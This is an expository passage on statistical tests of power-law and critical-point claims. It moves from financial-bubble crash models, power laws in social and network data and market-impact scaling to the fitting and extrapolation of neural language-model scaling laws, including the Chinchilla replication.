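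To see how this affects forecasts, Brée and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial price series from the formula and added noise that carried over from one day to the next. The average estimate of tc settled on the right date about 60 trading days in advance. But a real market supplies only one series, and the standard deviation of the estimate from a single series was about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the 95% range would therefore run from the day of the forecast to 120 days later. On real prices, leaving out the oscillations, the most distinctive part of the formula, made the estimated date only slightly less precise.

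In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) agree that the model is sloppy but consider the problem manageable. They recommend searching widely for starting values, trying several starting dates for the data, and keeping many good fits instead of a single best one. In their own test, they used artificial series of 240 days with a true critical time of day 300. The estimates averaged about day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days, or one-third of the 60 days remaining. Both tests used data generated from the formula, so they measure how precisely the formula would date the end of a bubble if it were correct.

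Estimates of the critical time vary more widely with real prices. Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, fitted a log-periodic model to daily S&P 500 prices from 1980 to 1986 and found a critical time 109 trading days after the end of the data. Two earlier analyses of the same period had found 158 and 294 days, and the crash came after 202. Grobys also fitted monthly prices from 1871 to 2022, restarting the calculation 500 times from random values. The estimated dates ranged from about two and a half years after the end of the data to 152 years, the latest the procedure allowed, yet the median fit was only about 0.1% worse than the best one. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the date it gives, and the same caution applies to AI forecasts that fit a curve with a singularity at a finite date.

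### Patterns in shuffled prices

Grobys's main experiment measured how often a common test finds the log-periodic pattern where none exists. For each of three data sets, Grobys built 1,000 artificial price histories from randomly drawn real price changes. These histories preserve the typical size of the price changes but not their order, so any log-periodic pattern in them arises by chance.

The test fits the formula, then checks whether the remaining errors keep returning to zero or drift away. Researchers have often used the standard augmented Dickey-Fuller test for this check, with thresholds from published tables. At the 1% level, about 1% of the artificial histories should pass.

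| Price data | Artificial histories that passed at the 1% level | Corrected p-value for the real prices |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | 84.8% | 0.596 |
| S&P 500, daily, 1980–1986 | 82.8% | 0.813 |
| Gold futures, daily, 2015–2024 | 81.0% | 0.058 |

The published thresholds are for raw data. Here a flexible curve has already absorbed much of the movement in prices, so the residuals look well behaved whatever the prices did. Grobys obtained correct thresholds by running the entire procedure on the artificial histories. Under these thresholds, neither S&P 500 series showed a significant pattern, and gold showed one only at the lenient 10% level.

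An earlier study by Lin and colleagues reported false positives in only about 0.2% of artificial series. Grobys attributes the difference to their use of a standard volatility model that may understate how erratic real markets are. Part of the difference may also arise because Lin and colleagues counted only fits whose constants fell within set limits, whereas Grobys's procedure forced every fit to stay within such limits. The high rates in the table discredit one way of confirming the pattern, but not every forecast made with the model. The corrected test has limited power to detect a short bubble at the end of a long series, so the result for 1980–1986 does not rule out a bubble before the 1987 crash.

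### The forecast record

Sornette and colleagues say the model has detected several bubbles in advance, including the oil bubble of 2006–2008, the Chinese stock bubble of 2009, and housing bubbles in Britain and the United States. Documented advance warnings are better evidence than retrospective fits, but the list does not give the number of warnings that failed.

The model's apparent reliability can depend on how a crash is defined. Lin and colleagues argued that the model raises few false alarms because all five bubbles they identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 preceded "well-known crashes". Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and found 12 in that period. Only two of these crashes followed the five bubbles, so by this definition three of the five warnings were false alarms and ten crashes came without a warning.

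Sornette and colleagues would object that the model describes bubbles, not crashes. A bubble can end gently, and outside news can cause a crash without a bubble. Of 49 exceptionally large market falls in an earlier study, they attribute 25 to bubbles, 22 to outside events and 2 to a prolonged Japanese decline. The distinction is reasonable, but unless criteria are set in advance, researchers can use it to explain away a false alarm as a bubble that ended gently, or a missed crash as the result of an outside event.

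Sornette and colleagues also made the theory harder to refute after critics checked one of its consequences. A hazard rate is a probability per day and cannot be negative, so the fitted price should never slope downwards. David Brée and Nathan Joseph pointed out that many published fits do slope downwards at times, and concluded that the link between price growth and crash risk fails for them. Sornette and colleagues call the point "well taken and convincing". They reply that such bubbles may belong to a different type that does not obey the link, which keeps the formula for those bubbles but gives up the economic reasoning behind it. They also say that most current work filters out fits with negative hazard rates.

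In November 2009 Sornette's group began a more rigorous test, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009). They wrote forecasts in sealed documents and published only a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. They sealed three forecasts on 2 November and a fourth in December, and revealed all four on 3 May 2010. The second volume (2010) covered seven more bubbles, and the third (2010) another 27. The group promised to report every case, success or failure. They wanted to test whether they could diagnose a bubble before it ended and forecast the period of its end better than chance. Judging the second claim also requires knowing how often a randomly chosen period of the same length would contain a turning point for assets that had risen as fast.

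### Whether the model explains crashes

Jhun and colleagues defend the possibility that a model that forecasts poorly might still identify why crashes happen, but they reject the closest parallel with physics. Crashes do not form a universality class, because their exponents disagree. Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister studied 88 years of Dow Jones prices and found no value around which β clustered. The exponents for 1987 and 1997 were within 5% of each other, but the one for 1929 was substantially different. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette had written that β and ω should be comparable across crashes if all crashes were critical points. Sornette has since replied that crashes resemble transitions in systems far from equilibrium, where universality is generally much weaker. He may be right, but he gives up a prediction that could have supported the analogy.

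Jhun and colleagues nevertheless find a looser similarity: the model connects many different networks with log-periodic prices. They combine this with the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. On their reading, markets crash when the network of traders reaches a state where small disturbances can spread across all scales, so breaking up the network in time would make a crash less likely. Because real markets are finite, they claim only that correlations become long compared with the size of the market.

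The defence shows what kind of explanation the model could give. Different crashes can share a cause without sharing an exponent, just as fires can start in the same way and spread at different rates. However, Jhun and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is well motivated and has good empirical support, and most of the criticism is directed at that assumption.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring how traders behave from how prices move. Sornette and colleagues list several other mechanisms that make price rises cause further rises, including the hedging of options, portfolio insurance and lending that expands in good times. Such feedback can produce faster-than-exponential growth even if no trader copies a neighbour. The oscillations are supposed to narrow the choice to hierarchical networks, but Grobys's results cast doubt on a common method of detecting them. Sornette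 has also noted that several mechanisms can produce the special symmetry behind the oscillations.

Independent evidence would have to come from the network. Researchers could record who follows whom, measure how far opinions spread as a bubble grows, and check whether weakening certain links lowers the risk of a crash. Jhun and colleagues suggest similar interventions, such as temporarily blocking information between particular institutions. They also use the model to criticise circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall, on the grounds that a halt leaves the network intact and may alert everyone to the danger at once. Some research suggests that halts can encourage panic, but this is not specific evidence for a critical network, because traders who only feared being unable to sell would behave in the same way.

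### Checks for other analogies

The dispute suggests how to examine similar claims about AI, such as the claim that an ability appears at a critical amount of training compute. The first step is to find where the critical value enters the derivation of the formula. If that part of the derivation is an assumption, the next step is to identify which other mechanisms would produce the same curve.

To compare exponents, the author should estimate one separately for each ability or family of models, with error bars, and say beforehand how close the values must be to count as agreeing. If the error bars are wider than the differences between cases, the comparison cannot show whether the exponents agree.

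A forecast should have a public date and state the score, the range of compute and the result that would count as a failure. It also needs to be compared with a rival forecast, such as a smooth curve with no critical value. Every attempt must stay in the record, including those the author later considers unsuitable for the theory. If each forecast has a 20% chance of coming true by luck, someone who makes ten independent forecasts has an 89% chance of having at least one success to report.

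## Checking power-law claims in economic and social data

Researchers have reported power laws in the sizes of cities, wars, fortunes and electrical blackouts. A plain power law has far fewer adjustable constants than the log-periodic crash formula, but it is still difficult to confirm or reject because several other formulas give almost the same curve over the range that most data cover.

Power-law claims in economic and social data are usually about distributions. A quantity x follows a power law if its probability density is proportional to x^(−α). If α = 2.5, for instance, values above 1,000 are about 32 times rarer than values above 100, and values above 10,000 are about 32 times rarer again.

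### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

The traditional check for a power law goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. Researchers plot a histogram on logarithmic axes, see whether the points fall on a straight line, and read the exponent from its slope. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) show that this method can mislead about both whether the data follow a power law and what the exponent is.

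They drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a lognormal distribution. (A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many random factors multiply.) All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. The density of a lognormal is a parabola on such axes, but a wide parabola curves gradually. In their example, its slope changes from about −1.6 at x = 15 to about −2.2 at x = 150, and the scatter of 100 points easily hides a bend of that size.

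The fitted slope can also be badly wrong when the power law is real. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a straight line to the histogram. The fit gave an exponent of 1.39 with a stated error of only 0.05, so a person doing the fitting would have seen nothing wrong in the output.

### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Their replacement begins by choosing a lower cut-off, xmin, because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. For each candidate cut-off, one fits a power law to the values above it and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The cut-off with the smallest gap is chosen. A cut-off that is too low includes data that do not follow the law, which biases the exponent, and one that is too high discards usable data.

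The exponent itself comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed values most probable. For continuous data,

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/xmin),

where the sum runs over the n values above the cut-off. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. With α = 2.5, that is 0.15 for 100 values and 0.015 for 10,000.

This formula returns an exponent for any data, so the third step is to test whether a power law fits. The test is to generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and fit a new power law to each. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own best fit than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. The refitting matters for the same reason as in Grobys's test of crash patterns.

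Finally, one compares the power law with rival distributions by calculating how probable the data are under each. If the difference is no larger than chance would produce, the comparison is inconclusive. This step is needed even after a good result in the third. For solar flares, the third step gave a p-value of 1.00, the highest possible, yet a power law with an exponential cut-off, which makes the very largest flares rarer, fitted clearly better.

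Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that others had conjectured to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed covered earthquakes, forest fires, the wealth of the 400 richest Americans, the sizes of web downloads, links to websites, visits to websites and the metabolic network of a bacterium. Comparing the power law with alternative distributions changed the conclusions considerably.

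| Support for the power law | Data sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | Word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* |
| Moderate: it fits, but so do rivals | 10 | City populations, wars, citations |
| Only with an exponential cut-off | 10 | Solar flares, earthquakes, telephone calls |
| None | 3 | Wealth, web downloads, the metabolic network |

The test did not significantly favour the power law over the lognormal, even for *Moby-Dick*. It ruled out the lognormal only for web downloads, which a power law does not fit either.

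Some of the fits that pass the test also rest on limited data. The fit for American cities applies only above about 52,000 inhabitants, which leaves 580 of the 19,447 cities and towns in the data. The fit for religious denominations uses only 39 of them, and the test can rarely reject a power law in samples of fewer than about 100.

Clauset and colleagues argue that choosing between two formulas that fit equally well makes a large difference to anyone who extrapolates. Suppose one distribution follows x^(−2.5) and another follows the same law multiplied by exp(−x/100,000). At x = 10,000 the two differ by about 10%, which sparse data would not reveal. At x = 1,000,000 the first makes such an event about 22,000 times more likely than the second.

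For other purposes, the exact form of the distribution is unimportant. An engineer protecting a network from overload may only need to know that very large files are fairly common, but a researcher inferring how the network grew needs to know the form more precisely.

### Statistical support and mechanism

In 2012 the applied mathematicians Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* that a power law should have both statistical support and a mechanism behind it. Johnston's *Pondering the power law* explains that the success of universality in the physics of phase transitions had raised hopes that a power law shared by earthquakes and measles outbreaks might also point to similar dynamics. Stumpf and Porter questioned this hope. They thought the record outside physics was poor, and that even statistically successful fits had "little more than anecdotal value".

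Power-law claims are hard to check partly because adding up many heavy-tailed quantities, in which very large values are fairly common, generally produces a total with a power-law tail. We can therefore infer little from the tail about what the individual quantities have in common.

Stumpf and Porter also wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical tests, and cited Clauset and colleagues. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a blog post, *Rah Power Laws*, that only three of those data sets had less than moderate support, and that no specific rival did significantly better on any of the three. He was right that most had not failed, since only seven of the 24 did. But to arrive at three, he counted a power law with an exponential cut-off as a success for the power law. Cosma Shalizi, one of the procedure's inventors, pointed out that the cut-off removes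 the giant events that make power laws alarming. Hanson, who was interested in catastrophes, conceded that this reduced his worst-case fears.

The same 24 data sets support the claims "seven failed", "three have no support" and "only one is convincing", depending on what "following a power law" means. None of these counts provides a mechanism that would explain a power law.

### Are scale-free networks rare?

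A larger dispute of the same kind concerns networks. A node's degree is its number of links, such as the number of friends a person has in a social network. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the degrees in three very different networks followed power laws, which made the networks "scale-free". Holme (2019) recounts in *Rare and everywhere* that they attributed this pattern to preferential attachment, in which nodes with more links are more likely to gain new ones, and argued that the pattern was universal.

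If the exponent of a network's degree distribution lies between 2 and 3, the average degree stays finite as the network grows, but the variance increases without limit because of a few enormous hubs. In theory, an infinite network of this kind has no epidemic threshold, so even a weakly contagious disease can reach a large share of the population.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. Many have several kinds of links, or links with a direction, so Broido and Clauset converted each data set into one or more simple graphs with a single list of degrees. They then ran the procedure described above on every graph and sorted the data sets by strength of evidence. The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

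| Category | Main requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law is plausible in at least half the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, and the law covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | As Strong, in at least 90% of the graphs | 4% |
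| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The lognormal fit better than the power law in 48% of data sets and worse in 12%, and the comparison was inconclusive in the rest. No social network reached the Strong category, but 28% of technological networks did.

The choice of sample affects these percentages. Networks of fungi and slime moulds made up 28% of the sample, and all fell into the Not Scale Free category, which is unsurprising for organisms that spread across a surface. Leaving them out raises the Weakest category from 29% to 40%, but the Strongest only from 4% to 5%. When Broido and Clauset counted a data set if just one of its graphs met the requirements, the Strong and Strongest categories merged and contained 18% of data sets. Another check, which needed no fitted curve, used the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree. This ratio should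 rise steeply with network size if most networks have exponents between 2 and 3, but it showed no such general trend.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied to the preprint that its standard was unrealistically pure. Testing real networks for an exact power law, they argued, is like expecting Newton's laws to give the results of empty space on an Earth with friction. Preferential attachment itself, the best-known source of scale-free networks, does not produce an exact power law. They proposed a wider definition from statistics, in which the share of nodes with degree above k has the form

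ℓ(k) × k^(−(γ−1)).

Here γ is the exponent of the tail and ℓ(k) is any function that varies slowly for large k, such as a logarithm. They applied three estimators of γ to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each, and called a network power-law if all three estimates were below 5. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks qualified. Of the directed networks, 24% qualified on both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% on at least one.

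Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no hypothesis test on a finite network can rule out a power law under the wider definition. The definition constrains the distribution only in the limit of infinitely large degrees, so the distribution can take any shape below a threshold, however high. They also call their own limit on γ arbitrary. A network with γ = 4.5 would count as power-law, although it lacks the infinite variance that first made scale-free networks interesting.

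Another reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), applied finite-size scaling, a method from physics, to smaller networks made by randomly sampling nodes from each original. Many of the networks behaved as the scale-free hypothesis predicts. This tests the hypothesis more directly because it examines how the distribution changes with size. However, a random sample from today's network is not the same as the network at an earlier stage of its growth.

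Holme suggests separating "statistical" scale-free networks, which are finite and testable, from "emergent" ones, which approach a power law as they grow. The distinction is useful because the two claims require different evidence. Someone planning for an epidemic on a particular network needs to know its actual degrees, so Broido and Clauset's results are the relevant ones. Claiming that a network approaches a power law requires knowing how it grows, and for many networks nobody recorded the growth.

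### Complaints about physics in economics

Before these disputes, a group of economists had raised similar objections to econophysics, the application of statistical physics to the economy. In *Worrying trends in econophysics*, Gallegati, Keen and colleagues (2006) credited the field with important findings in finance and industrial economics, but complained that econophysicists did not know the existing economic research, resisted rigorous statistical methods, believed that universal regularities could be found in many areas of economic activity, and explained their findings with unsuitable models.

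The last complaint worried them most. Many of the models treated trade like collisions between gas molecules. When two molecules collide, one can gain only as much energy as the other loses. If money behaves the same way, the total is fixed and statistical physics can predict how it ends up distributed. But in a real economy, banks create money when they lend, and production adds new goods. Such a model may match the observed distribution of wealth, but it derives that match from a false premise.

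In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that money is not conserved and adds a deeper reason for doubt. In physics, conservation laws follow from symmetries, such as the fact that experiments give the same results today and tomorrow, and economic life has few comparable symmetries. He also agrees that physicists had expected universal exponents without evidence of a critical point. The exponents for large price movements range from about 2 to 7, depending on the market.

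McCauley rejected the rest. He said several leading groups had never assumed that money was conserved. He thought econophysicists were right to distrust economics textbooks, whose lessons should be "either abandoned or tested empirically". He also complained that economists choose a model first and then adjust its constants until it fits data whose behaviour keeps changing. His own group started from the histograms and built a model to match them. That avoids one kind of bias, but as McCauley stresses, many models can fit the same finite data, so a model built from histograms still needs testing on new data.

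Paul Ormerod, one of the four critics, revisited the subject in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016). He concludes that the field had made important additions to knowledge but still had little influence on economists or policymakers. He names the neglect of economic research and weak statistics as continuing obstacles. Ormerod is assessing his own earlier warning, but the tests of power laws described above independently support at least his complaint about statistics.

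### The square-root law of market impact

One regularity from econophysics has held up much better. An investor who buys a large block of shares pushes the price up, and therefore usually splits the order into many small ones. The whole series is called a metaorder. According to the square-root law, its average effect on the price is

I = Y σ √(Q/V),

where Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number traded that day, σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its price swings) and Y is a constant of order one. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by 0.4%. As *The "double" square-root law* (2025) notes, the effect does not depend on how long the investor takes to complete the purchase.

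Researchers had long disagreed about whether the exponent is 1/2 for every stock or only close to it on average. Settling this required records of individual traders, which hedge funds held but rarely shared. For *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) obtained anonymised records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as a single metaorder and estimated a separate exponent for each frequently traded stock. The exchange changed its systems in 2015, so they counted stocks before and after the change separately, which gave 2,299 estimates.

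The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 between stocks. Sato and Kanazawa then simulated price series in which every stock had an exponent of exactly 1/2. The simulations also gave an average of 0.489, so the small shortfall comes from the estimation method. The simulated standard deviation was 0.062, so limited data explain most of the spread. If the remainder reflects real differences between stocks, their standard deviation is only about 0.035. Exponents for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493, with a much wider spread that was also close to the simulated one.

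Two well-known theories predict that the impact exponent varies across stocks. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues tie it to the distribution of metaorder sizes, and Doyne Farmer and colleagues tie it to the distribution of the number of small orders in each metaorder. In both theories, the impact exponent equals the tail exponent of the relevant distribution minus 1. Those tail exponents are typically around 1.5, so both theories correctly predict an impact exponent of about 0.5 for a typical stock. They also predict that stocks with higher tail exponents have higher impact exponents, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such correlation for either theory.

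This is the sort of evidence that was missing for market crashes, whose exponents disagreed. But it covers only one exchange, and the law is supposed to hold worldwide. The mechanism is also less certain than the formula. The result favours theories in which the exponent does not depend on the details of the market, including one based on the "latent" order book, the orders that traders would place at other prices but have not yet placed. Sato and Kanazawa leave a direct test of such theories for later. *The "double" square-root law* moves towards such a test by using the same Tokyo data to break the law into smaller components, and argues that market impact has a mechanical origin.

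### What carries over to neural scaling laws

The square-root law is more like a neural scaling law than the distributions of city sizes or network degrees are, because it relates two quantities. The points on a loss curve are measurements at amounts of compute that a researcher chose, not random draws from a distribution. The maximum-likelihood formula for α therefore does not apply to them, and neither do the biases that come from fitting a line to a histogram.

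Power laws should be compared with rival formulas for loss curves too, but the comparison is harder in one respect. The exponents are small, so the excess loss falls only modestly over a wide range of compute, and many smooth curves look straight on logarithmic axes over such a small vertical range. Researchers who claim that loss follows a power law should therefore report how well other formulas with the same number of constants fit the same training runs, and whether the differences in fit are larger than the variation between repeated runs.

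Researchers who report a scaling law should also state the smallest and largest models in the fit and why they left any out. They may have good reason to drop very small models, just as Clauset and colleagues drop small cities. But if they drop models until the remaining points look straight, the selection is partly responsible for the straight line. To check for this, they can generate artificial loss curves from a rival formula, apply the same selection, and see how often a convincing power law appears.

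The Tokyo test is a demanding model for testing proposed mechanisms. A theory may predict the right average exponent by luck, as the two rejected theories of market impact did for typical stocks. Scaling exponents derived from the statistics of language have so far matched measured exponents on two collections of text. Repeating the comparison on many collections with clearly different exponents would show whether the predicted values vary with the measured ones.

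## Fitting the loss curve and predicting larger models

A laboratory can forecast a large language model's loss by first training a series of smaller models. It fixes a recipe that covers the network design, the training text and settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). It trains models of several sizes with this recipe and records their losses. Next it chooses a formula, often a power law plus a floor, and uses a program to find the constants that best fit the measured losses. Putting the large model's compute into the fitted formula gives the forecast. The laboratory can then test the forecast by training the large model with the same recipe and comparing its actual loss with the predicted one.

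Many researchers use the Huber penalty to measure how closely a curve fits the data. The penalty grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, which limits how much a single failed run can shift the curve.

### Two answers about compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. With plenty of data, the loss fell as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. When compute was used as efficiently as possible, the loss fell as C^(−0.050), where C is the amount of compute. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Under both formulas, the loss approaches zero as N or C grows. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten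 eventually but saw no sign of it at the upper end of their range.

The fits also implied how to divide a larger compute budget, C, between a bigger model and more text. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with 100 times as much compute should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so that with 100 times more compute, both should be ten times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70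 billion parameters and four times as much training data, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. This result supports training smaller models on more text, but comparing two models isn't enough to determine the best ratio.

One of their three methods derived the allocation from a formula for the loss:

L = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. The loss is then lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens grow equally fast. The exponents here apply only to the excess over the floor, so they are not comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, which apply to the whole loss.

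Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced the two groups' disagreement to how each counted parameters, as Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues recount in *Skaling* (2026). Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a two-layer network of width 128 has 6.4 million embedding parameters and only about 0.4 million others. In a 48-layer network of width 1,600, embeddings make up about 5% of the total. The larger network has about 3,750 times as many parameters as the smaller one if embeddings are left out, but only about 230 times as many if they are included. Leaving out embeddings can thus make the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

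Tomer Porian and colleagues pointed to other causes: how the groups counted the computation in the last layer, how well they tuned the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) at each scale, and how they warmed up the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues generally raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps regardless of model size, and a fixed warm-up is a larger share of a short run. These choices matter most for small models, but the extrapolation extended their effects to very large amounts of computation.

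### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also had a problem. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. They excluded five outliers with very little training text for their size and refitted the formula to the other 240. The table compares their constants with the unrounded originals, which they found in the original paper's source file. The last two rows come from putting the stated sizes into each formula.

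| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor L0 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent α, for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent β, for tokens | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss, 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two formulas agree almost perfectly for a model of typical size in the study but differ by 0.05 at the scale of Chinchilla, which used 4,900 times more compute.

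The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. At Chinchilla's compute budget, a ratio of 70 would mean a model of about 37 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. The refit gives a ratio of about 20, consistent with Chinchilla and with the other two methods in the original study. The replication therefore corrected the formula without changing the main recommendation.

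The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber penalties over their runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers much smaller, so their fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The paper also added to the error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The early stop also explains a suspiciously precise result. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. The original program estimated the uncertainty by refitting resampled data, but each refit stopped so early that the constants hardly moved from their starting values.

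### Two curves that fit equally well

Even a perfect search for the constants can leave the forecast undecided. Let x be compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose that a laboratory has trained models from x = 1 to x = 100. Consider two candidate curves:

high floor: L = 1.8 + 1.2x^(−0.15)

low floor: L = 1.5 + 1.5x^(−0.113)

| Compute x | Loss, high floor | Loss, low floor |
|---|---|---|
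| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.650 | 2.656 |
| 100 | 2.401 | 2.391 |
| 1,000 | 2.226 | 2.187 |
| 10,000 | 2.101 | 2.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.951 | 1.815 |

From x = 1 to x = 100, the curves never differ by more than 0.01. A lower floor with a slower decline looks like a higher floor with a faster one until the curve starts to level off. If repeated runs of the same model vary by about 0.01, the laboratory can't tell which curve is right. At x = 1,000,000, the high-floor curve predicts a loss of 1.95 and the low-floor curve predicts 1.81. The low-floor curve reaches 1.95 at x ≈ 42,000, while the high-floor curve needs about 25 times more compute. One more run at x = 1,000, where the gap is about 0.04, would probably show which curve is right.

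Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a way to find every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one. They divide the possible values of the constants into boxes and rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted losses. Two opposite corners of a box give the highest and lowest losses that any curve in it can predict for a given run. They discard a box if even the smallest errors it allows would give a worse fit than one already found. Otherwise they split it and repeat. A related search gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the forecasts of all the nearly best curves.

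In one artificial data set, two curves came within 1% of the lowest possible fitting penalty. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the fitted runs, they differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. For each of four real sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, Mlodozeniec and Frei also looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard Chinchilla procedure returned. These curves' estimates of the compute needed differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread comes from poor searching, since the standard procedure returned curves with penalties 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

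An error in the exponent also matters more the further the prediction is from the small runs. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) note that the uncertainty grows with the logarithm of that distance. If the floor is known exactly, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by about 5% at 100 times the compute and by about 15% at a million times.

### Forecasts checked against larger models

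OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, it predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, without using any partial results. It fitted a power law plus a floor to models that used "at most 10,000x less compute" (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). That wording is ambiguous, but the report elsewhere mentions models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, so the forecast probably extended to at least 1,000 times the compute of the largest small model. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error, and outsiders can't repeat the fit because the company has not released the underlying runs.

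In the particle physics study *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 data points from models that used up to 3 × 10^18 operations, then trained five larger models.

| Parameters | Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
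|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26%, and the largest error was for the model closest to the fitted range. These are errors in the total loss, which fell by only 3.5% from the smallest of the five models to the largest, so an error of 0.66% is not negligible. The formula predicted a fall of 0.024 across the five models, and the actual fall was 0.028.

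The study has two further limitations. The models were classifying jets into 210 categories, not predicting the next token in a text. Uslu and colleagues also measured the loss on the training data. The small models made less than one full pass through that data, so every jet was new to them, but the five large models made about 2.8 passes, and seeing the same jets again may have lowered their loss.

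The forecasts worked even though the fit could not determine the loss floor, which might be anywhere between 0 and about 0.2. The fit can evidently be used to forecast loss at 113 times the fitted compute, but not to establish the lowest loss such models could ever reach.

Videau and colleagues tested forecasts on language models. They argue that the Chinchilla formula wrongly treats model size and data as separate, since extra text may help a large model more than a small one. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

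L = L0 + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The main test used 404 models with up to 6.4 billion parameters from an existing collection called Farseer. They sorted the models into 14 groups by the ratio of tokens to parameters, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and fitted each formula to all the remaining runs together. The average error on the 112 held-out runs was 0.60% for the new formula and 2.34% for Chinchilla's. When Videau and colleagues tested the Chinchilla formula on runs inside the fitted range, it explained more than 99% of the variation, so a close fit there did not guarantee a good forecast.

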